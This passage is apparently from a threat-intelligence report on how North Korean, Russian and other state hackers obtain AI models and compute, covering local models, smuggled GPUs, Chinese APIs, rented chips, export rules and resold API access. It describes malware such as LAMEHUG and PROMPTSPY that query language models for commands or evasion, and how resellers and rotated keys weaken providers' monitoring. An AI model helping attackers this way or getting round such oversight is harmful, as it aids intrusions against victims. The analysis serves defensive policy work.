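Genians doesn't name any model that the group ran. Ollama can run open-weight models from developers including Meta, Mistral, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Genians describes models3.json, a file in the GPT4All folder, as a list of the models that the program used and managed. But GPT4All's developer publishes its catalogue of available models under the same file name, so the file may list the models the hackers could have chosen rather than those they used.

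The only clue to the hardware is a set of software packages for CUDA 11 and 12, two versions of Nvidia's system for running calculations on its graphics cards. The hackers presumably had an Nvidia card or hoped to get one. Both versions work on cards from as early as 2014, so the packages give little indication of which card it was. A programmer can also download them without owning a card, and all three programs can run a small model slowly on an ordinary processor. Genians published no evidence of data-centre chips.

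The group's collected software included copies of Whisper, OpenAI's freely available speech-to-text model. Its largest version has about 1.5 billion parameters, which take up 3 GB at 16 bits each, so it would run well on a ten-year-old gaming card. The hackers could use it to transcribe stolen recordings of calls and meetings, then search the text.

Kimsuky was still using American services. In the same logs, an operator translated a technical question into English and pasted it into ChatGPT. Members of the group also used Cursor, an American programming tool that relies mainly on hosted models, and had collected packages for connecting their own programs to OpenAI's. So in 2026 the group used local programs alongside American AI, but the local programs would still work if all its accounts with American services were closed.

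### Research, factories and electricity

North Korea has studied AI for about three decades. Its early work included Eunbyul, a 1998 program that plays the board game Go, according to *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (Kim, 2024), a survey excerpted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Later work included wargaming and surveillance, and North Korean researchers collaborated with foreign scholars until recently. *김정은 시대 북한의 사이버-AI 국가전략* (윤훈희, 2025), a South Korean study of the country's AI strategy, reports that one of these researchers published papers with Chinese scientists and set up a joint venture with a Chinese company.

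윤훈희 also lists 19 papers on AI and computer networks from the first 2025 issues of three North Korean journals. They cover subjects such as Korean speech recognition, face detection and air pollution forecasts, and many use methods well known abroad. One describes a question-answering system, but it uses a type of neural network older than today's language models. None of the 19 titles mentions a large language model. The papers are only a page or two long and military research is secret, so they are an incomplete guide to what the country can do.

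In June 2025, the AI institute at Kim Il Sung University in Pyongyang announced that it aimed to use GPT technology to replace even intellectual labour, according to The Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Ventures into AI*. The state also planned to raise science spending by 9.5% in 2024 and 9.0% in 2025, while total spending was to grow by less than 4% a year. But the government publishes only percentages, so the actual sums could be small.

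North Korea's military intelligence agency has its own AI unit, Research Center 227. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* describes it as one of several new units near the universities that train the country's hackers and AI specialists. It opened in March 2025 with about 90 specialists, according to cyberwarrior76's summary of other reports. No public evidence connects the centre to Kimsuky's local models or to any particular attack.

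Ninety capable people could adapt open-weight models and write software around them, but training a strong model would require far better hardware than anyone has documented in North Korea. Suppose the country had 1,000 RTX 2070s, gaming cards from 2018 that each perform at most about 60 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 15% of their peak speed, they would need about 17 years to do the computing for one training run the size of GigaChat 4's:

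4.9 × 10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 60 trillion × 0.15) ≈ 5.4 × 10^8 seconds

North Korean factories can't supply the missing chips. South Korean authorities have observed only three semiconductor plants in operation, according to The Moscow Times, and there is no sign that any makes AI chips. Electricity is another obstacle. 윤훈희 describes the power shortage as chronic, and running 2,100 H100s, about what Sber would have needed to train GigaChat 4 in three months, takes nearly 3 megawatts day and night.

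North Korea has asked Russia for help. A treaty the two countries signed in June 2024 names AI among the fields for joint research. In 2025 Kim Kwang Hyok, who directs the university's AI institute, told a pro-Pyongyang outlet in Japan that North Korea was sending students, interns and researchers to countries including Russia. He acknowledged that sanctions were a serious obstacle. According to The Moscow Times, a former South Korean diplomat doubted that Russia could supply advanced chips, because it has to import its own.

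That doubt applies to a national programme, but Russia may have chips equal to about 10,000 H100s and could easily spare a few servers for North Korea, a useful ally. There is no public evidence that it has done so.

### Smuggled graphics cards

The most direct claim that North Korean hackers are getting modern chips comes from a single anonymous source. Daily NK's *North Korea smuggles high-end computers and GPUs from China* (2026) reports that in January, North Korean trading companies began importing large quantities of computers and parts, including top-of-the-line GPUs. The source, who is in China, said the buyers were generally powerful agencies that oversee hacking teams or military research. Smugglers took the banned goods across the border from China's Liaoning and Jilin provinces. The Seoul-based outlet doesn't specify which GPUs were smuggled or how many, and says only that they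 are "presumably" for hacking, weapons and AI.

Other evidence makes the smuggling route plausible. Dealers in China openly sell chips that the United States restricts, and growing legal trade between China and North Korea makes a few boxes of cards easier to hide. That trade reached $325.8 million in April 2026, the highest monthly figure in eight years, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2026).

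The claim that the GPUs are top of the line has less support. In June 2026 the Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a think tank under South Korea's intelligence service, published a study of North Korean AI. NK News (2026) reports that the study found older Nvidia graphics cards and Qualcomm chips. According to the Human Rights Foundation (HRF), most of the hardware dated from 2016 to 2018 or was second-hand and smuggled. But INSS relied on university publications, and a hacking unit with a new Nvidia H200 would not disclose it in a journal, so both the claim and the study could be right.

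The table shows what different cards could run at 4 bits per parameter if the operator keeps a quarter of the memory free for the text the model is processing.

| Hardware | Memory | Largest model | Public evidence of it in North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 980 (2014) | 4 GB | 6 billion parameters | Kim Il Sung University's labs, in an older report by Daily NK |
| RTX 2070 (2018) | 8 GB | 12 billion | Probably the card that INSS found |
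| High-end gaming card | 24 GB | 36 billion | None that names a card |
| Server with eight H100s | 640 GB | 960 billion | None |

### How "banned Nvidia chips" became a cause of crypto theft

An earlier INSS report, from 30 November 2025, described lightweight programs for recognising faces, tracking objects and imitating voices, and said these could speed up cryptocurrency thefts if hackers built them into their existing tools (MLex, 2025). Many articles based on that report make a much stronger claim, that North Korea uses banned Nvidia chips to steal cryptocurrency. CryptoRank kept INSS's condition, writing that crime could rise "if North Korea were to leverage" such automation.

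Other outlets dropped it. Patrick's *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto* said INSS had found North Korea using the chips to accelerate AI-driven cybercrime. It also mentioned that crypto hacks had cost $172.5 million that November. That was the total for all hackers worldwide, and flaws in code caused most of the losses. OECD's *North Korea Uses Banned AI Hardware to Boost Crypto Theft* (2025), an AI-generated summary, then combined the two statements and said North Korea's AI tools had contributed to the $172.5 million in losses. None of the earlier accounts gives evidence for that.

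The chip is also less impressive than it sounds. Several reports, including Blockonomi's *North Korea Boosts AI Research with Banned NVIDIA GPUs, Fueling Cyber Attacks*, call it the GeForce RTX 2700. Nvidia has never sold a card with that name, so the reports probably mean the RTX 2070. That card is banned only because UN sanctions forbid selling any electronics to North Korea, and anyone in South Korea can buy one second-hand.

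### Why a hacking unit can manage anyway

A unit needs one graphics card per machine to run a small model. That is enough for the short jobs that Kimsuky's software collection would suit. A 24 GB card costs a few thousand dollars and fits in a suitcase, so customs checks and export controls can do little to keep units from getting one.

Some operators live outside North Korea, so they don't need to bring a graphics card into the country. In 2022 the US government warned that thousands of North Korean IT workers were earning money for the state by taking remote jobs under false names, and that those abroad lived mainly in China and Russia. *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker* (Kim and Kim) reports that the workers shifted their operations mainly to Europe in late 2024, though this may describe where they looked for jobs more than where they lived.

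Most of these workers are there to earn wages, not to hack. But some have permission to steal from their employers, and money from the programme goes to established hacking groups, according to 38 North. An operator in the Chinese city of Shenyang can buy a gaming graphics card in a shop, run it on a reliable power supply and download a model over a normal internet connection. Chinese or Russian police could shut such an office down, though, so its staff depend on the host country's tolerance.

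It is unclear where the Kimsuky operators were. They used a Chinese-language version of WPS, an office program, which might suggest they were in China or had bought a computer there. The logs also list one computer's manufacturer as "Arirang", a brand North Korea uses for phones and tablets. Genians warns that this isn't enough to identify the machine.

North Korea can also afford the chips, because it steals cryptocurrency on a large scale. By 2020 this theft had become central to the government's survival, according to 38 North's *From Digital Kleptocracy to Rogue Crypto-Superpower* (2026). The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* counts $6.75 billion stolen in 263 incidents between 2016 and early 2026, including $2.06 billion in 2025 alone. Three servers with eight H100s each, enough to run Kimi K3, would cost about $800,000 at the price Russian buyers paid in 2024. North Korea's hackers stole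 that much every three and a half hours, on average, in 2025. Even at ten times the price, the servers would cost less than the hackers stole in an average day and a half.

The hackers can't freely spend all the cryptocurrency they steal. They have to convert it through cash-out services, as RUSI's *North Korean Crypto-to-Fiat Activity* describes. This takes time, and the services keep a share of the money. Much of the rest goes to the weapons programme. But a unit that brings in hundreds of millions of dollars could make a strong case for buying a server, especially if it expected the server to help it steal more.

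### What still gets in the way

Getting the hardware is probably North Korea's hardest problem in running large models. A gaming card is a consumer product, while an eight-card server weighs more than 100 kg, comes from a few manufacturers and attracts investigators' attention. A smuggler can bring one in, but repairing it would be at least as hard as in Iran.

A computer with one gaming card draws about half a kilowatt, and three H100 servers draw about 30 kilowatts. North Korea has frequent power cuts, but a military intelligence agency can presumably get priority on the grid or run a generator. It would still have to keep power and cooling steady for days during a long task.

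Internet access matters mainly for getting new models. 윤훈희 cites an estimate that fewer than 100,000 people in North Korea can reach the worldwide web, and Baek (2025), in *Digital Architecture of Control*, writes that the state reserves access for very specific purposes and users. Those users include hackers. A model that runs on one gaming card is small enough to download overnight on a slow line or carry home on a memory stick.

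Kimsuky's hackers may have stored their learning materials as files because their internet access was limited. They saved whole web pages and dozens of programming components, which a person with a good connection would rarely do. Genians thinks they put the components in a pictures folder to hide them. They may also have been preparing to work on computers without internet access.

A lack of skills is the limit that North Korea can most easily overcome. The saved tutorials were for beginners, so at least some of the group had little experience with AI. But they were already programmers, and a programmer can learn to connect an existing model to a program in weeks. Other North Koreans learn while foreign employers pay them. 38 North describes an IT worker who used a language model to answer questions during an interview with an AI company. On the same day, about 20 other companies expressed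 interest in hiring the worker for AI jobs.

### From a small model to a long attack

A model that fits on one gaming card is about a year behind the best American models in general ability, and one that fits on an RTX 2070 would be weaker still. This gap matters little for short tasks, but the open-weight models that have completed long attacks in tests need one to three servers with eight cards each.

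A unit without a server could try two cheaper substitutes, the first of which is to link gaming cards. GLM-5.3 takes up 377 GB at 4 bits per weight, so it would need 16 cards with 24 GB each to hold the weights, and about 20 to leave room for the agent's growing record of its work. The cards would have to sit in several computers and exchange data over a network, which would make the model slower and the set-up harder to maintain.

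The other substitute is a second-hand server with 512 GB of normal memory. It could hold the same model, but would write at most about 20 tokens a second. If an attack used all 100 million tokens that AISI allowed in its tests, and a twentieth of those were output, writing the output would take almost three days. The server would also have to read the other 95 million tokens without a GPU, so the attack could take weeks. A patient spy might accept that, but it rules out making the many attempts that make up for an unreliable model.

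As of August 2026, nobody had publicly documented an AI agent carrying out a whole North Korean attack by itself, according to cyberwarrior76. But Kimsuky was collecting software for building one. The packages Genians found include several for building agents that plan steps and use tools, and one that lets programs call different models, local or hosted, in the same way. If the group builds an agent around a small model on one card, it can later connect the same agent to a much stronger model with few code changes.

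## Chinese services, rented chips and resold accounts

An operator without a server can still use a strong model on someone else's. Besides the American companies' own services, there are four main ways to do this. In each, different outsiders could read the requests or end the service.

| Option | Who can read the requests | Who can end the service |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese developer's service | The developer and the Chinese state | The developer and the Chinese state |
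| An open-weight model on another company's service | The host | The host and its government |
| Rented chips running the operator's own copy of a model | The owner of the chips, with some effort | The owner and its government |
| Resold access to a closed American model | The reseller and the American developer | The reseller and the American developer |

### Chinese developers' services

Chinese developers publish model weights and also sell access to their models over the internet. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek serves a large international user base from hardware in China. People in Moscow or Tehran can use its chatbot for free.

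Long agent tasks need the paid API, which is harder to get because of payment restrictions. Visa and Mastercard stopped Russian-issued cards from working abroad in March 2022, and sanctions keep Iranian and North Korean banks out of most international payment systems. These restrictions can stop ordinary users, but state hackers already rent servers and buy domain names abroad under false names, so paying for an AI account should add little difficulty. North Korean operators who live in China can use local services much as other residents do.

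Chinese companies may still turn some of these users away, because a company that does business with a sanctioned state risks American sanctions itself. Alibaba, which sells cloud services worldwide, has more to lose than DeepSeek. Access could therefore differ between companies and change at short notice.

Cost is no barrier to using DeepSeek V4-Pro. One 100-million-token attempt on AISI's simulated company network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, which would pay for about 70 attempts with V4-Pro at $1.19 each. However, V4-Pro did not get as far into the network, so each of its attempts is worth less.

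AISI allowed for this by also comparing costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. On those tasks, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. AISI ran the open models on other companies' servers, so its actual costs may have differed from these figures.

At these prices, a server is also hard to justify on cost alone, so the main reasons to self-host are secrecy and control. Russian buyers paid an average of $270,000 for each of the smuggled Dell servers. That would pay for nearly 5,900 attempts with GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's service. A hacking unit that made ten attempts a day would take more than a year and a half to spend that much, and it would not have to pay for electricity or repairs.

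Secrecy matters more to a Russian or Iranian unit than to a Chinese one, because anything it sends to DeepSeek could end up with China's Ministry of State Security. A Russian operator's requests could show which organisations Russia is attacking, which software flaws it knows about and what it has stolen. Friendly states spy on each other, and Beijing might learn more by quietly reading the requests than by blocking them.

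Beijing could also order a developer to close the accounts, perhaps after an attack that embarrassed China or as part of a deal with Washington. There is no public record of such an order, but an operator who depended on a Chinese service would have to accept the risk. A unit could reduce the damage by using the service for public information and ordinary programming, and a small model on its own machine for stolen files. Kimsuky could divide its work the same way using its local programs.

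### LAMEHUG and the dependence on a Western host

Anyone can host an open-weight model, so companies in many countries sell access to the same Chinese models. A hacker who distrusts Beijing can choose a host outside China but then depends on that host and its government.

Russian hackers have already used a Chinese model in this way. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, found malware in emails that attackers had sent to government bodies from a hacked account. CERT-UA named the malware LAMEHUG and linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a group tied to Russian military intelligence, according to Security Affairs' *LameHug*. Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) notes that CERT-UA did not explain the attribution.

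The malware LAMEHUG used an Alibaba programming model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, to write its commands, whereas most malware carries its commands with it. LAMEHUG carried descriptions of what it should do and sent them to the model through Hugging Face. According to MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues hacking methods, the model wrote one-line Windows commands for collecting documents and details about the computer, and the malware ran them.

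IBM researchers quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands* thought this approach could let attackers change tactics without sending new malware and make the malware harder to detect. LAMEHUG itself gained little flexibility because its descriptions were fixed. Its makers could have asked the model for the commands beforehand and put them in the program, so the malware looks more like an experiment.

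The attackers used Qwen, a Chinese model, but reached it through Hugging Face, an American company. Hugging Face could therefore interrupt the operation by cancelling the access keys in the malware. The infected computers could then no longer get commands from the model, even though Qwen's weights would still be free to download.

APT28 probably didn't need to depend on Hugging Face. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 16 GB and fits on one gaming graphics card. The group may have chosen Hugging Face for convenience, or because a connection to a site that many programmers use attracts less attention than one to an unknown server.

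Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) has since described two pieces of malware that depend on a closed American model in the same way, though it links neither to a state. HONESTCUE prompts Gemini for code that helps it avoid detection. PROMPTSPY, which infects Android phones, sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen and gets back instructions on where to tap. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTSPY, but its makers had expected to lose access and built it so they could replace its Gemini keys remotely. Cancelling a key may therefore stop such malware only until its operators supply another.

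### How much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad

An operator who rents chips and installs a model on them gets more privacy than one who uses a hosted model, because the owner of the chips doesn't normally handle the requests. Chinese AI developers rent chips on a far larger scale, to train models on hardware they can't import.

In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200s, equivalent to about 37,500 H100s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their newest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, where Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity for five to seven years. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through foreign cloud services. In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment described the rentals as legal.

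Nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies rent in total. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the figure between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The range is so wide because its two ends measure different things. The lower figure adds up rentals that journalists and companies have reported. The upper one estimates how much computing power is available for anyone to rent:

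| Step in the upper estimate | H100e left |
|---|---|
| AI chips sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 | 20 million |
| Without sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services | 16 million |
| Without the chips that leading American AI developers use | 11 million |
| After an adjustment for Nvidia's smaller customers | 9 million |

Chinese companies could reach 9 million only if they rented nearly all of these chips and left none for banks, universities and other customers. King thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000 if the press reports are accurate. ChinaTalk separately estimates about 1 million. Unreported rentals would raise King's figure, and deals that companies announced but never completed would lower it.

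Epoch AI can estimate how many chips Google or Microsoft owns, but cloud companies rent out some of their chips, so even a better count would show little about who uses them. If the companies track how much their Chinese customers use, they don't publish the figures, and King knows of no company that reports them to the American government.

Even 670,000 H100e would equal about a third of the roughly 2 million inside China. Losing that supply would hurt Chinese developers far more than Chinese hackers, who could find 24 cards in China.

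### The rule of 19 November 2026

The United States had restricted chip sales to China for four years but had not restricted most rentals. Its new rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding those restrictions by using data centres in other countries, according to the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026).

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that these are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are all under such an embargo.

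"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the American government's measure of a chip's computing power. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equates 790 million TPP with about 50,000 H100s, which gives roughly 15,800 for each chip:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work together as one. By the earlier estimate, a training run the size of GigaChat 4's would take 760 H100s a little over eight months, which is very slow for a leading developer. A Chinese company might try to rent just under the limit from several unconnected sites, but training one large model works best when the chips are close together.

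Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The main threat to a foreign data centre is therefore losing future deliveries of American chips, which is a strong threat to a growing cloud company but a weaker one to an owner that has all the chips it needs. The same rule adds licence requirements for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer's parent company is American.

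BIS also makes claims about the legal status of earlier rentals, but Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, so its details may still change.

The rule could slow Moonshot, which gets part of its computing power from chips outside China. The company may keep some of that supply, because BIS can grant licences and smaller rentals remain legal.

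Longer gaps between releases would affect every hacker who relies on Moonshot's open-weight models. For example, if the company went from releasing a model every six months to every twelve, the average age of its newest model would rise from three months to six. Hackers in all four states would then typically be working with a model three months older, unless Z.ai or DeepSeek, which face the same rule, released a better one in the meantime.

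### Whether identity checks would catch a hacking unit

The rule is very unlikely to affect a hacking unit directly. The 24 H100s that can run Kimi K3 total about 380,000 TPP, or 3% of the 12 million limit. More than 30 hacking units could each rent that many chips from the same data centre before its owner reached the limit.

A separate American rule does involve identity checks. The US reviews H200 sales to China case by case and requires safeguards that include checks on customers and remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Exporters must give BIS a list of planned remote users who are based in, or have a parent company in, any of eight places, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They must also confirm limits on remote access and on transferring model weights, according to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips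 Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. These requirements apply only to chips sold under that policy, not to other chips for rent around the world.

Checks like these work best against customers who use their real names. Tencent can't easily hide a $1.2 billion contract, and its parent company is public knowledge. A hacking unit can rent chips through a small company in a third country, with papers that don't name the company's real owner. At an assumed $3 per card per hour, renting 24 cards for a week would cost about $12,000, an ordinary bill for a start-up. The cloud provider would have to spot that company among thousands of similar customers.

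North Korean IT workers use false identities to pass job interviews and background checks at foreign companies. Kim warned in 2024 that cloud services could expose providers to sanctions risks because AI can cross borders without a physical shipment.

Identity checks may still help investigators after an attack. If they trace it to a rented server, they can ask the owner for payment records, contact details and connection times, and may be able to obtain a copy of the server's contents. They couldn't get similar evidence from a server in a military office in Moscow. Checks also make renting slower, which matters most to a unit that often has to replace its servers. The checks would be more likely to catch a careless contractor than an experienced intelligence service.

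### Resold access to American models

People who can't open an account with Anthropic or OpenAI can buy access from someone who has one. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) linked this trade to a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

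The NCSC's post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), covers attackers in general, many of whom may be criminals. But Martin also reports an FBI warning that state-sponsored groups use Artex, the program the NCSC has seen most often. No public figures show how many of these groups connect Artex to a resold model, an open model or their own account.

Most buyers are probably not hackers. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes a large open market whose customers include professors, students and programmers. Access to Claude can cost as little as a tenth of the official price. Okta, a company that sells identity-checking software, reports in *Free tokens for sale* that the Chinese-language trade appears to be much larger than its English-language criminal counterpart.

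Anthropic has tried to shut out these intermediaries. In February 2026 it reported one network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, and in April it began asking some users for a government ID and a live photo. The market continued after that. Qian explains that different people supply the accounts, run the services and find the customers, so banning one seller leaves the rest of the trade in place.

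*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched the published code of research projects and found 17 such services, which appeared in 187 papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 have since closed. The search covered only public research code, so the full market must be larger.

Buyers may not get the model they pay for. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 offers from three of the services by comparing their answers with those of known models. Eleven failed this identity test, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. An operator who pays for Claude could unknowingly receive a weaker model, perhaps one that anyone can download free, and that could ruin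 a long attack.

Resellers can also keep a copy of every request and answer. Some Chinese developers say resellers make their real profit by selling these records, though Qian could not confirm how common this is. A spy who sends stolen documents through a reseller could expose them to an anonymous seller, that seller's customers and any government that can pressure either.

Resale hides who is asking, but the American company also receives the requests, so its filters still check them and the model can still refuse. Qian argues that resale still weakens monitoring, because the company sees the reseller's address and may not notice that requests from several accounts belong together.

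An operator has little reason to accept these risks to save money. At a tenth of the official rate, an attempt with Opus 4.6 on AISI's network would cost about $8.50. That is less than the $46 for GLM-5.2 but about seven times the $1.19 for V4-Pro. Resold access makes most sense for a short, difficult task that reveals little about the target and needs a better model than any open one.
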